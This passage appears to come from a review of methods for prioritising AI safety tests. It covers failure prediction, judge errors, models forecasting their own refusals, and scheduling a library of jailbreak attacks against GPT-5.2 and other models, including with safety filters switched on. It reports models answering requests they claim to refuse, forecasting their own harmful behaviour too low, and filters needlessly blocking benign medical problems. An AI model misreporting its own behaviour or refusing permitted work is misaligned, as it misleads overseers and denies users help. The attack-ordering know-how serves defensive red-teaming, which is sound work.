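| Boosted trees, text features only | 196 (2.48) | 24 (1.12) |
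| Average similarity to the five most similar failing prompts | 190 (2.40) | 36 (1.68) |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that failed | 183 (2.31) | 39 (1.82) |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text features | 129 (1.63) | 33 (1.54) |
| Boosted trees, benchmark labels only | 99 (1.25) | 32 (1.50) |
| Longest prompts first | 65 (0.82) | 35 (1.64) |
| Shortest prompts first | 45 (0.57) | 6 (0.28) |

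The third and fourth methods need no trained classifier. The tester uses the embeddings to find the prompts most similar to the one she is scoring, then checks their results in the shallow run. For Qwen, the better of these two methods found only 11 fewer hidden failures than the boosted trees, and Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Most testers could reasonably start with a similarity method and switch to a classifier only if it did clearly better on their own data.

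Gemma's best result, 44 hidden failures and a lift of 2.06, came from a larger set of 1,819 features that included the benchmark's labels and measures of how the prompts relate to one another. On Qwen, that set did slightly worse than the smaller one. Broadwater and Broadwater found no record that they had chosen which features to report before seeing the deep results, and they treat the comparison as exploratory. With this many methods compared, the best one on each model will look a little better than it is.

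Prompt length predicted hidden failures poorly. Running the longest prompts first helped with Gemma but did worse than chance with Qwen. Running the shortest first did worse than chance with both models, so Qwen's hidden failures were most common among prompts of medium length.

The similarity results are direct evidence that failures cluster, but only in the sense that prompts with similar wording or meaning tend to have similar failure probabilities. A prompt that resembles known failures is therefore more likely than average to fail. If failures were unrelated to the prompts' content, every ranking based on content would have a lift of about 1.

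Failures can cluster in this sense without forming separate groups that have safe prompts between them. Clustering also doesn't show that neighbouring failures have the same cause or that one change to the model would fix them all. Even in Qwen's top tenth, 292 of the 493 prompts produced no failures in 150 responses each.

The pattern also differs between models. Text features alone worked nearly as well as the full predictor for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma. In another test, Broadwater and Broadwater sorted the prompts into 48 groups by their embeddings and used features such as each group's size and density to rank them. The lift was 2.30 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. A list of risky prompts made for one model may therefore be of limited use for another, though Broadwater and Broadwater did not test one model's ranking on the other.

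### How judge errors affect a ranking

GPT-4o-mini judged both the responses that trained the predictor and the responses that tested it. One of the two authors scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 80% of them. The judge caught 73 of the 96 responses that the author marked as failures. It also flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the author passed, all of them for not refusing properly. The author marked as failures all 12 responses that the judge labelled outright harmful.

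A judge's mistakes change the failure rate a tester sees. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relationship:

judged failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

Here TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. In the sample of 200, TPR is 73/96, or 76%, and FPR is 17/104, or 16%. These figures can't hold for the whole experiment, because the judged failure rate would then be at least 16%, and Gemma's was 0.63%. The sample was evidently not random, since the judge had flagged 90 of the 200 responses, or 45%, compared with about 4% of all responses in the deep runs.

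The real false-alarm rate must be much lower, but deep evaluation magnifies the effect of even a tiny rate. If the judge wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000, a completely safe prompt has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in 150 responses. False alarms alone would be enough to produce Qwen's 790 hidden failures at a rate of about 1 in 860, and Gemma's 214 at about 1 in 3,900. A check of 200 responses is far too small to measure rates like these. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that automated attacks that collect many responses to each harmful request had inflated success rates, partly because more responses gave the judge more chances to make a mistake.

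Random false alarms can't explain the ranking's success, however. If they were equally likely on every prompt, no predictor could tell where they would occur, and their lift would be 1. Mixed in with real failures, they pull the measured lift down towards 1 and make the ranking look worse than it is. If a fifth of Qwen's hidden failures were random false alarms, the lift for the real ones would be (2.54 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 2.9.

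Judge errors are more troublesome when their rates depend on the prompt, because they can then change the order in which prompts rank. If TPR and FPR are the same for every prompt, the formula keeps prompts in the right order as long as TPR is larger than FPR. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time on questions about hacking, where the judge catches 76% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The judged failure rate is 1.6%. On questions about medicines, the model fails only 0.5% of the time, but the judge has a false-alarm rate of 3% because it mistakes careful general advice for a failure to refuse. The judged failure rate there is 3.4%, so the safer topic is wrongly ranked as the riskier one.

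A predictor trained on these verdicts would learn to rank medicine prompts near the top. The same judge would then flag many of them in the deep run, making the ranking look accurate. Part of the measured lift could therefore come from predicting the judge's mistakes, and the published results do not show how much.

Using a second language model as judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that one automated judge had made with high confidence. Language-model judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts on the same items, compared with about 121 expected. The study used general grading tasks, but safety judges could well share errors too.

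Statistical corrections work better when they allow for such differences. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimated failure rates from a judge's verdicts and a small set of human labels, and was more accurate when it modelled the judge's errors separately for different groups of items. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates measured on one system cannot in general be applied to another, because they can depend on what the judge reads. For the same reason, one error rate for both Qwen and Gemma could be wrong for each of them.

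The most useful check would be to have people read the flagged responses from the 201 hidden failures in Qwen's top tenth and from a random sample of the 589 ranked lower. If false alarms were equally common in both groups, the judge's mistakes would not explain why the ranking looked good. Broadwater and Broadwater validated the judge on responses in general but did not make this comparison.

### Other prompts and other configurations

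A second experiment used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests for harmful help. Broadwater and Broadwater tested only Qwen on it, first with five responses per prompt and then with 20 more. They did this with and without a short system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests.

Without the safety prompt, 277 requests passed the first five tries, and 21 of them failed later. The top tenth of the ranking contained three of the 21, a lift of 1.41, but about a third of random selections would do at least as well. With the safety prompt, there were only two hidden failures. The top tenth contained one of them, a lift of 4.98, but about one random selection in five would also contain at least one. Under StrongREJECT's own scoring criteria, the top tenth contained two of 16 hidden failures without the safety prompt and two of 8 with it. These counts are too small to confirm or contradict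 the AIR-Bench result.

The experiment shows how much a configuration change can matter. Adding the safety prompt cut the share of unsafe responses from 6.2% to 0.6%, and the number of requests that failed at least once in 25 tries from 57 to 6. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a separate predictor for each condition, so they did not test whether a ranking made before such a change would still work after it.

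Older test results may also be a poor guide after a model is updated. Inspect Evals' *AIR Bench*, a ready-made version of the benchmark for evaluators, gave refusal rates for GPT-4o about 10% different from the published ones. It used a version of the model from August 2024, while the original study used one from May. Other differences in the setup may have contributed, but a tester who relied on the older results could easily have looked for failures in the wrong places.

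The AIR-Bench experiment also did not test the ranking on a new kind of prompt. The folds kept categories apart, so the predictor scored categories it had not trained on, but all of them came from the same benchmark. AIR-Bench consists of single messages, while many real conversations have several turns. Broadwater and Broadwater say the results do not establish that the method works in new domains or on real traffic.

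Newer models may fail so rarely that the predictor has almost nothing to learn from. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* page, which has results for 66 models, marks the benchmark as saturated, a label evaluators use when scores are too close to the top to tell the best models apart. If a model almost never fails in five responses, the tester would need a larger first run, harder prompts, or a source of predictions that doesn't depend on earlier failures.

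## Asking a model whether it will refuse

When a model passes almost every test, a tester has few failures to train a predictor on, but she can still ask the model what it would do. Refusals are a convenient place to start because she can check the model's prediction by sending it the request. A 2026 experiment did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

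Each model first saw a request that a user might send to an AI assistant. It had to forecast whether it would refuse (yes or no), rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and rate the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The same model then received the request in a new conversation that did not include the forecast. A language model classified the response as full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

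The 300 requests covered ten topics: weapons and explosives, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Each topic had 30 requests across five harm levels, with ten at the middle level and five at each of the others. The most harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests that Larsen also used. Adding two paraphrases of each request gave 900 wordings per model, except for Llama, which received 1,070. These counts add up to 3,770 forecasts, 16 more than the stated total of 3,754. The discrepancy is unexplained but too small to change the results.

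| Model | Accuracy of forecasts | Wrong forecasts (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 39 of 900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 63 of 900 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 100 of 900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 214 of 1,070 |

### Sensitivity and response bias

A forecaster can be wrong because it can't tell which requests it will refuse, or because it leans towards one answer. Signal detection theory separates these two problems. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model forecast, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had forecast a refusal. From these come sensitivity, written d′, and response bias, written c:

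d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model that forecasts refusal equally often whether or not it later refuses has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means its forecasts separate the two cases better. A negative c means the model is biased towards forecasting refusal. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, the rates were calculated after adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

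Sonnet 4's errors show how the two measures differ. It forecast a refusal and then answered 60 times, but forecast an answer and then refused only three times. Suppose for illustration that it refused 450 of the 900 wordings and answered the rest. Its hit rate is then 447/450 and its false-alarm rate 60/450, which gives a d′ of 3.5 and a c of −0.66. The model is very good at distinguishing wordings it will refuse from those it will answer, but it is clearly biased towards forecasting refusal.

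All four models had a d′ between 2.4 and 3.5. If the underlying scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC between about 0.96 and 0.99. Llama's sensitivity was also high, and its low accuracy came from a strong bias towards forecasting refusal. With equal numbers of refusals and answers, a model with a d′ of 3 would be right 93% of the time if it had no bias (c = 0), but only 81% of the time if c were −1.2.

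The choice of requests partly explains these figures, because a set that runs from mild questions to openly harmful ones contains many easy cases that any sensible forecaster would mostly get right. The experiment also didn't compare the model's forecasts with an outside predictor's, so it doesn't show how much the model's own forecast added. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) describes one such predictor, a classifier that predicted ChatGPT's refusals from the prompt alone with 76% accuracy on 985 hand-labelled questions. That figure can't be fairly compared with 95.7%, because the model and the questions were different. A fair comparison would test a second model on the same 900 wordings, or a rule that predicts refusal above a certain harm level. Without one, high accuracy can't establish that the model has inside knowledge of itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel,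 2026) found that classifiers with access only to the input matched models' reports about their internal states.

### Requests near the boundary

Accuracy on requests that the model refused inconsistently fell to between 56% and 79%, depending on the model. Testers most need forecasts for these requests, because if a model refuses one wording and answers another, someone can find the weakness by rephrasing.

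With one response to each of three wordings, an inconsistent request has either two refusals and one answer or one refusal and two answers. A forecaster that knew the more common result for each request and predicted it for all three wordings would be right 67% of the time. The model that was right 56% of the time did worse than that, and the one that was right 79% of the time must have picked up some of the differences between wordings.

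One response per wording is weak evidence of inconsistency, though. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time in every wording, three responses will all agree 73% of the time, so the request will usually look consistent. The same randomness can affect how forecasts are scored. If the model refuses a wording 80% of the time, "refuse" is the best forecast, yet it will count as an error one time in five. Larsen found that this variation depends heavily on temperature. When he ran Llama 3.1 8B with five random seeds, 5.1% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Testing each wording 20 times would show how many of the wrong forecasts were due to chance.

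Accuracy also varied by topic in the refusal-prediction experiment, where weapons requests were consistently the hardest to forecast. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, copyright requests were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The refusal-prediction experiment did not include copyright among its ten topics, so its overall accuracy may be higher than it would be on a set that did.

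### Which error matters

If a model wrongly predicts that it will refuse a harmful request, a tester may skip that test and never see the failure. The opposite error, predicting an answer and then refusing, is much less serious because it only wastes a test. Sonnet 4 made 20 times as many errors of the first kind as of the second.

A wrong forecast isn't necessarily a safety failure. If a model predicts that it will refuse a harmless request and then answers it, the forecast was wrong but answering was correct.

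| Forecast | Response | If the request is harmful | If the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuses | Safe | Needless refusal, correctly forecast |
| Refuse | Answers | Failure that the forecast hides | Correct behaviour, wrong forecast |
| Answer | Refuses | Safe, but a wasted test | Needless refusal that the forecast hides |
| Answer | Answers | Failure, correctly forecast | Correct behaviour |

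Sonnet 4 therefore missed at most 60 failures in this way, and probably fewer, because some of those requests may have been harmless. The table also shows that a model can fail without making a wrong forecast. If it forecasts that it will explain how to build a weapon and then does, the forecast is right but the response is still a failure. A tester therefore can't work out from accuracy alone how many failures she would find.

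To look for failures, she would sort only the harmful requests by forecast. She would first run those the model forecasts with high confidence that it will answer, then the uncertain ones, and finally those it forecasts with high confidence that it will refuse. With the illustrative split used above, 3 of Sonnet 4's 393 forecasts of an answer were wrong, compared with 60 of its 507 forecasts of a refusal (12%). She could therefore rely on the forecasts of an answer and use some of her test runs to check a random sample of the forecast refusals.

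### Sending doubtful forecasts to a reviewer

Testers can also divide the work by confidence rating. In confidence-based routing, they accept the forecasts the model is most confident about and send the rest to a person, who runs the requests and reads the responses. The next table is calculated from the published percentages, with counts rounded.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts among all 900 | 39 | 100 |
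| Less confident forecasts, sent to review | 135 (15%) | 117 (13%) |
| Wrong forecasts among those reviewed | 26 (19%) | 20 (17%) |
| Share of all wrong forecasts caught | 67% | 20% |
| Lift over random review | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Wrong forecasts among those accepted | 13 of 765 (1.7%) | 80 of 783 (10.2%) |

For Sonnet 4.5, routing works well. Reading the 135 routed responses catches about two thirds of the wrong forecasts, while reading a random 135 would catch about six of them. For GPT-5.2, routing helps little. 80% of the wrong forecasts had the highest confidence rating, so a reviewer would have to read almost every response to find them.

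Calibration explains part of the difference. Expected calibration error, which groups the forecasts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.216 for Llama. A model with Llama's accuracy that always claimed certainty would score 0.20, so Llama's ratings were about as poorly calibrated as constant certainty. With Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, such a model would score only 0.043, so Sonnet 4.5's low error comes partly from being right so often. The lift of 4.4 is better evidence that its ratings are useful.

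A tester won't know which pattern a new model will follow, but she can find out with fairly little work by checking a random 50 of its most confident forecasts. At the rates above, these would contain about five errors for GPT-5.2 and about one for Sonnet 4.5. If she finds several errors, she should not use the model's confidence to decide what to skip.

Like other uses of forecasts, routing saves money only when each test is expensive. If she wants 20 responses to each of the 900 wordings, testing them all takes 18,000 calls to the model. Forecasting all 900 and then collecting 20 responses to each of the 135 doubtful wordings takes 3,600. The second plan still misses a third of Sonnet 4.5's wrong forecasts, as well as any failures the model forecast correctly and confidently. To catch those failures, she would also need to test the harmful requests it predicted it would answer.

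### What counts as a refusal

All of these results depend on the judge's labels, which were only spot-checked, and another judge could have labeled some responses differently. When Larsen had two language models label the same responses as refusal, partial help or compliance, using the same instructions, they agreed 89.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The two models disagreed on more than twice as many responses as Sonnet 4.5 predicted wrongly, although two judges would disagree less often if they had only two labels to choose from. Sonnet 4.5 made only 24 fewer errors than Sonnet 4, so another judge could plausibly narrow or widen that gap.

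*CT0* (2026) describes a language model for cybersecurity that missed 48.9% of its own refusals when asked to judge the responses it had just written. A separate classification component of the same system labelled 96.5% of those responses correctly. A simpler method that only looks for keywords makes most of its errors on partial refusals, where the model declines one part of a request and helps with another.

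Scoring yes-or-no forecasts in the refusal-prediction experiment required reducing its four labels to two, and the results depend on where the line is drawn. GPT-5.2's result changes a good deal, possibly because of how it was trained. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, to give as much safe help as it can instead of refusing outright. Such a model might explain how a class of explosives works but leave out the recipe. It is unclear whether that counts as a refusal, so some of the wrong forecasts may be disagreements about what the word means.

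Testers would do better to ask whether the response will contain what they want to prevent, such as usable instructions. The judge could then apply the same criterion, and a partial answer without those instructions would count as a pass.

### Stated rules and broader forecasts

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models, but two related studies compare what models report about themselves with what they do. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their policy for each of 45 categories of harm and compared these policies with their responses to benchmark prompts. Llama 3.3 70B's stated policy was to refuse without exception in 36 categories, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was to do so in 34. Their responses matched their stated rules only 25% and 29% of the time, respectively. Responses from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, matched 80% of the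 time, excluding 13 categories where it gave no usable policy, sometimes because it refused to describe one.

The most common mismatch, a model claiming absolute refusal and then complying, resembles Sonnet 4's pattern, but Mittal's scoring allowed hardly any other result. All 14,072 mismatches came from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and the scoring treated every kind of stated rule as a forecast that the model would refuse them. Only an answer could therefore count as a mismatch. The study shows that models often answer requests in categories they claim to refuse, but it can't show whether they overpredict refusal more often than they underpredict it.

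Two other features probably made the models look less consistent. About 95% of the SORRY-Bench prompts were altered versions, rewritten in slang, misspelt or translated, and GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but only 23% of the altered ones. Mittal counted a long response as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases. If those phrases were only in English, long refusals in other languages would have counted as compliance. Some categories were also barely harmful. In one, DeepSeek broke its own rule by writing a Facebook post that promoted Hinduism.

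*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) included newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast how often they would show a behavior under different conditions, and compared the forecasts with measured rates on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gives way when the user objects to its correct answers on exams in different subjects. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, so a tester couldn't use its forecasts to decide which subjects to test first.

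Across all models, the average correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.04 when the model had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it could read the exact questions (1 would be perfect). On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, newer models were not clearly better than smaller ones, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.32 when given the exact questions. The forecasts also erred in the models' favour, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

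These low correlations are hard to compare with an accuracy of 95.7% because the tasks are different. A model forecasting a refusal reads one request, and the requests range from mild to blatant. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across conditions that often differ only slightly, such as two exam subjects. Their results are more like the fall in accuracy on inconsistently refused requests, because in both cases the forecasts became much less useful once the easy differences were gone.

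Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' measured rates were a better guide for ordering tests than asking the tested model. The average of those rates had a correlation of 0.53 with the tested model's rates. A tester who already has results for several models could start with the conditions in which those models failed most often. This didn't work everywhere, and on one set of tasks for AI agents the correlation was slightly negative.

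### Refusals that come from a filter

With the newest models, a refusal may come from outside the model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) recorded 1,945 refusals by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Almost every request in one set of medical diagnosis problems was refused, each time by a block that returned no text. Three other models refused none of these problems. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models simulate software environments, 99.4% of 3,696 refusals came with a notice about restricted cybersecurity content.

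The refusal-prediction experiment tested how well models forecast their own written responses, so it isn't evidence that they can forecast a separate filter. Some filters would be hard for anyone to predict. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a choice between a sure option and a gamble. On one version of the task, the system refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, and the filter gave no reason. The filter may also block the forecasting question, because that question contains the whole request.

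A tester can partly deal with this by recording blocks separately from written refusals and comparing the model's forecasts only with the written refusals, but she would still have to repeat the measurement whenever the filter changed. On *GlobeBench*, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41%. Conversation length can also matter. Claude Opus 5 refused 41% of items that depended on something up to 40 turns back and 73% of those that depended on something earlier. Forecasts about single messages would miss this difference.

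## Using a language model to choose which known attacks to test first

Many testers keep a library of known attacks, which are reusable ways of presenting a harmful request that make a model more likely to comply. An attack that works on one request or model often fails on another, and running the whole library on every request takes many queries. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares four ways of ordering the attacks in a library of 30, with a limit of five attempts per request. Two of them used a language model that read descriptions of the attacks.

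The researchers tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Google's Gemma-4-26B on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. For each request, they tried attacks in order until one caused the model to fail or they had made five attempts. This takes at most 500 attempts per model, compared with 3,000 for running every attack on every request.

The main measure is Success@K, the share of requests for which at least one of the first K attempts succeeds. On GPT-5.2, trying attacks in an order based on past success rates succeeded on the first attempt for 36 of 100 requests and within five attempts for 77, so Success@1 was 36% and Success@5 was 77%.

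Success@K never falls as K grows, so two results are comparable only at the same K. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method was counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second was judged on a single response.

### Three sources of information and four policies

The first source is each attack's past success rate, which the researchers measured on 50 AdvBench requests that were not in the main test.

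The second is a language model's judgement. GPT-4o read the request, a description of the tested model and a description of each attack, then ranked all 30 attacks. Its instructions were to rely mainly on how well each attack suited the request and the tested model, to use past rates as supporting evidence, and to avoid putting near-duplicate attacks at the top. GPT-4o also wrote the descriptions, using the attacks' code and the models' published documentation.

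The third source is feedback, meaning the results of attacks on earlier requests to the same model in the same configuration. The researchers fixed the order of attacks for each request before testing it, so the results from one request could affect the order only for later requests.

| Policy | Past rates | Language model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | Yes | No | No |
| Language-model ranking | Yes | Yes | No |
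| Thompson sampling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combined policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The combined policy turns GPT-4o's ranking into points, from 30 for the first attack down to 1 for the last. It then adds the logarithm of (1 + successes) / (1 + failures) to each attack's points and sorts the attacks by total.

### Thompson sampling step by step

A tester who always repeats the attack that has worked best so far may never find a better one, but giving every attack the same number of tries wastes some on poor attacks. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. One solution is Thompson sampling, which *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials.

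The method describes what the tester knows about each attack's success rate with a beta distribution, the same kind of curve used earlier for prompts' failure probabilities. Its two parameters, α and β, act as running counts of successes and failures. In the scheduling experiment, the method worked as follows:

1. Start each attack with α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1, where p is its past success rate.
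2. Before each request, draw one random number from every attack's distribution and sort the attacks from the highest draw to the lowest.
3. Run the attacks in that order until one succeeds or five have failed.
4. Add 1 to α for an attack that succeeded and 1 to β for each one that failed. Leave the others unchanged.

Here is one round with two made-up attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
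| Past success rate | 60% | 20% |
| Starting α and β | 4 and 3 | 2 and 5 |
| Average, α / (α + β) | 57% | 29% |
| Random draw | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Result | Runs second, succeeds | Runs first, fails |
| Updated α and β | 5 and 3 | 2 and 6 |
| New average | 63% | 25% |

Attack B ran first because its draw was higher, which happens about 12% of the time with these starting values. After the update, that chance falls to 5%. The tester therefore still tries B occasionally, but less and less often if it keeps failing.

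The draws also direct exploration to where it is useful. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. After many tries, the first option's success rate is estimated at near 60% and the second's at near 40%. The third's is also estimated at near 40%, but from only a few tries. Thompson sampling picks the first option 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never, because the third could still turn out to be the best, unlike the second.

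Thompson sampling estimates one success rate per attack, averaged over all requests, so it can't account for an attack that works on some kinds of request but not others. A language model that reads the request might predict which attacks suit it.

### What the language model adds

The researchers ran all four policies on GPT-5.2, both with and without the past rates. Without those rates, the fixed ranking is a random order.

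| GPT-5.2, no added safeguard | Success@1 with past rates | Success@5 with past rates | Success@1 without | Success@5 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 36% | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| Language-model ranking | 39% | 79% | 20% | 55% |
| Thompson sampling | 43.2% | 77.6% | 40% | 64% |
| Combined policy | 44% | 79.8% | 32% | 61% |

Without past rates, GPT-4o's judgement raises Success@5 from 19% to 55%, so a language model can do a useful part of the ranking from descriptions alone. When past rates are available, its judgement adds only two points, which is two requests out of 100 and could easily be chance.

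The 19% baseline for GPT-5.2 is unreliable, though, because the researchers probably shuffled the attacks once and used that order for every request. The result may therefore depend heavily on which attacks landed in the first five places. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the random order had a Success@1 of 15% and a Success@3 of 72%. Such a steep rise would be very unlikely with a new random order for each request, because the first attempt would then do as well on average as the second or third. An average over many shuffles would be a better baseline. The language model probably helps, since it also raised Success@1 from 15% to 47% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 18% to 34% on Gemma-4-26B, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

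GPT-4o may also have remembered some of the attacks' reported results instead of working out from the descriptions which would succeed, since the attacks came from published papers and the prompt named each one. Repeating the test with the names hidden would be a simple way to check.

Feedback did better than the language model's judgement on GPT-5.2, with a Success@5 of 64% against 55%, but a nine-point gap on 100 requests is not conclusive. The evidence for feedback's advantage is stronger on the first attempt, where feedback alone reached 40% against the language model's 20% on GPT-5.2, 78% against 47% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 47% against 34% on Gemma-4-26B. By the fifth attempt, the two were about equal on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B.

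Without past rates, combining the language model with feedback was sometimes worse than using feedback alone. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the combination had a Success@1 of 47%, the same as the language model without feedback. This is probably because the scoring formula gives feedback too little weight. An attack with 78 successes and 22 failures gains only 1.2 points, which moves it up about one place in a list of 30. If GPT-4o ranks that attack tenth, it will stay near tenth despite strong evidence that it works. The researchers could have given feedback a larger weight, but they report only this one.

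Exploring also makes results worse when the existing ranking is already good. When past rates were available, Thompson sampling lowered Success@1 from 92% to 86.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59% to 49.8% on Gemma-4-26B, because some random draws put weaker attacks first.

### When the configuration changes

The researchers then repeated the GPT-5.2 tests with three safeguards, one at a time. One reconstructs the request behind a prompt, another checks altered copies of the prompt, and the third is a safety filter, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The past success rates still came from tests without any safeguard. Each cell gives Success@1, then Success@5.

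| Policy | No safeguard | Reconstructed request | Altered copies | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 36% / 77% | 12% / 62% | 27% / 51% | 3% / 19% |
| Language-model ranking | 39% / 79% | 31% / 67% | 27% / 54% | 5% / 28% |
| Thompson sampling | 43.2% / 77.6% | 25.4% / 62.2% | 26.2% / 54.8% | 5.4% / 25.4% |
| Combined policy | 44% / 79.8% | 39% / 67% | 27.6% / 55% | 14% / 34.6% |

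With the safety filter, the fixed ranking's Success@5 fell from 77% to 19%, partly because the ranking was out of date. The attack ranked first was no longer among the ten most successful, and the attack ranked seventh was now the best. A tester who kept the old order would have used many of her five attempts on attacks that the filter had made much less effective.

The rest of the fall occurs because the filter blocks many attacks, so any order would do worse. The combined policy reached 34.6%, so a better order could recover at least 15.6 of the 58 lost points. It's unclear how many more it could recover, because the researchers don't report how a random order or the best possible order would do with the filter on. They calculated success rates across all 30 attacks in this configuration, so they should have the data to work out both.

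They also measured the change by comparing the difficulty of the 50 earlier requests with that of the test requests. A request's difficulty is the share of attacks that fail on it. The largest gap between the two cumulative curves was 0.08 without the filter and 0.63 with it, where 0 means identical curves and 1 means no overlap. The requests clearly became much harder, but this doesn't show that the old order of attacks became less useful. If the filter had halved every attack's success rate, the requests would also have become harder and the old order would have been as good as before. To measure how far a ranking has gone out of date, a tester should compare the attacks' order before and after the change.

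Feedback corrects an outdated ranking more slowly when the tester gives the old results more weight. In the two-attack example, suppose attack A stops working after a filter is added. Its average falls below B's starting average after only eight failures in a row because the starting formula treats the past rate as if it came from five tests, although the researchers had measured it on 50 requests. If they had counted all 50, A would need 95 failures to fall below B, and the test would be nearly over by then. Russo and colleagues found in simulations that starting from poorly chosen distributions delays learning.

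The researchers knew when the configuration had changed and restarted the feedback each time, but a tester may not know, because a provider can alter a filter without announcing it. For success rates that drift, Russo and colleagues suggest moving α and β a small part of the way back to their starting values before each update. With a 1% move each round, an old result loses half its influence after 69 rounds. This keeps the tester from becoming so sure of an order that she stops checking it.

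Learning from feedback also depends on luck, especially when successes are rare. With the filter on, Thompson sampling had only about 25 successes to learn from in about 443 attempts over 100 requests. Its Success@5 varied by 7 points across five orderings of the requests, while the combined policy's varied by only 1 point. The language model therefore made the results more stable as well as better.

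### What the predictor costs

On GPT-5.2 without safeguards, ranking the attacks with GPT-4o used far more tokens (words or parts of words) than it saved. The attacks used 3,535 tokens per request with the fixed ranking and 178 fewer with GPT-4o's ranking, but GPT-4o used 11,885 tokens to produce one ranking. The next table gives the attack tokens per request and the total tokens, including GPT-4o's, per successful request.

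| Policy | Attack tokens, no filter | Total per success, no filter | Attack tokens, filter | Total per success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 3,535 | 4,600 | 13,321 | 70,100 |
| Language-model ranking | 3,357 | 19,300 | 20,233 | 114,500 |
| Thompson sampling | 2,426 | 3,100 | 11,557 | 45,500 |
| Combined policy | 2,446 | 18,000 | 10,731 | 65,200 |

These totals overstate the language model's cost, because about 90% of its input was the same for every request, and providers can cache such text and charge less for reusing it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price and nearly all of GPT-4o's tokens were input, each ranking would cost as much as about 2,300 full-price tokens. The combined policy would then cost the equivalent of 5,900 tokens per success without the filter, which is still more than Thompson sampling, and 37,600 with the filter, which is less than Thompson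 sampling. This calculation assumes that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 tokens cost the same, which may not be true.

Tokens matter less if a person has to read every response. The combined policy needed an average of 3.89 attempts per request with the filter, compared with 4.55 for the fixed ranking. Over 100 requests, that means 66 fewer responses to read, which probably matters more than the tokens.

Measuring the past rates also takes attempts, which the budget doesn't count. Testing 30 attacks on 50 requests takes 1,500 attempts, almost six times the 260 that the fixed ranking made on GPT-5.2 in the main test. Having those rates raised Thompson sampling's Success@5 from 64% to 77.6%. Measuring them may be worthwhile for a tester who reuses them many times, but not for one who expects the configuration to change soon.

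### What stopping at the first success leaves out

Stopping at the first success saves attempts, but it shows only that a weakness exists. If the first attack succeeds, the tester doesn't learn whether the other 29 would also work on that request. A developer who blocks that one attack could wrongly conclude that the model now handles the request safely.

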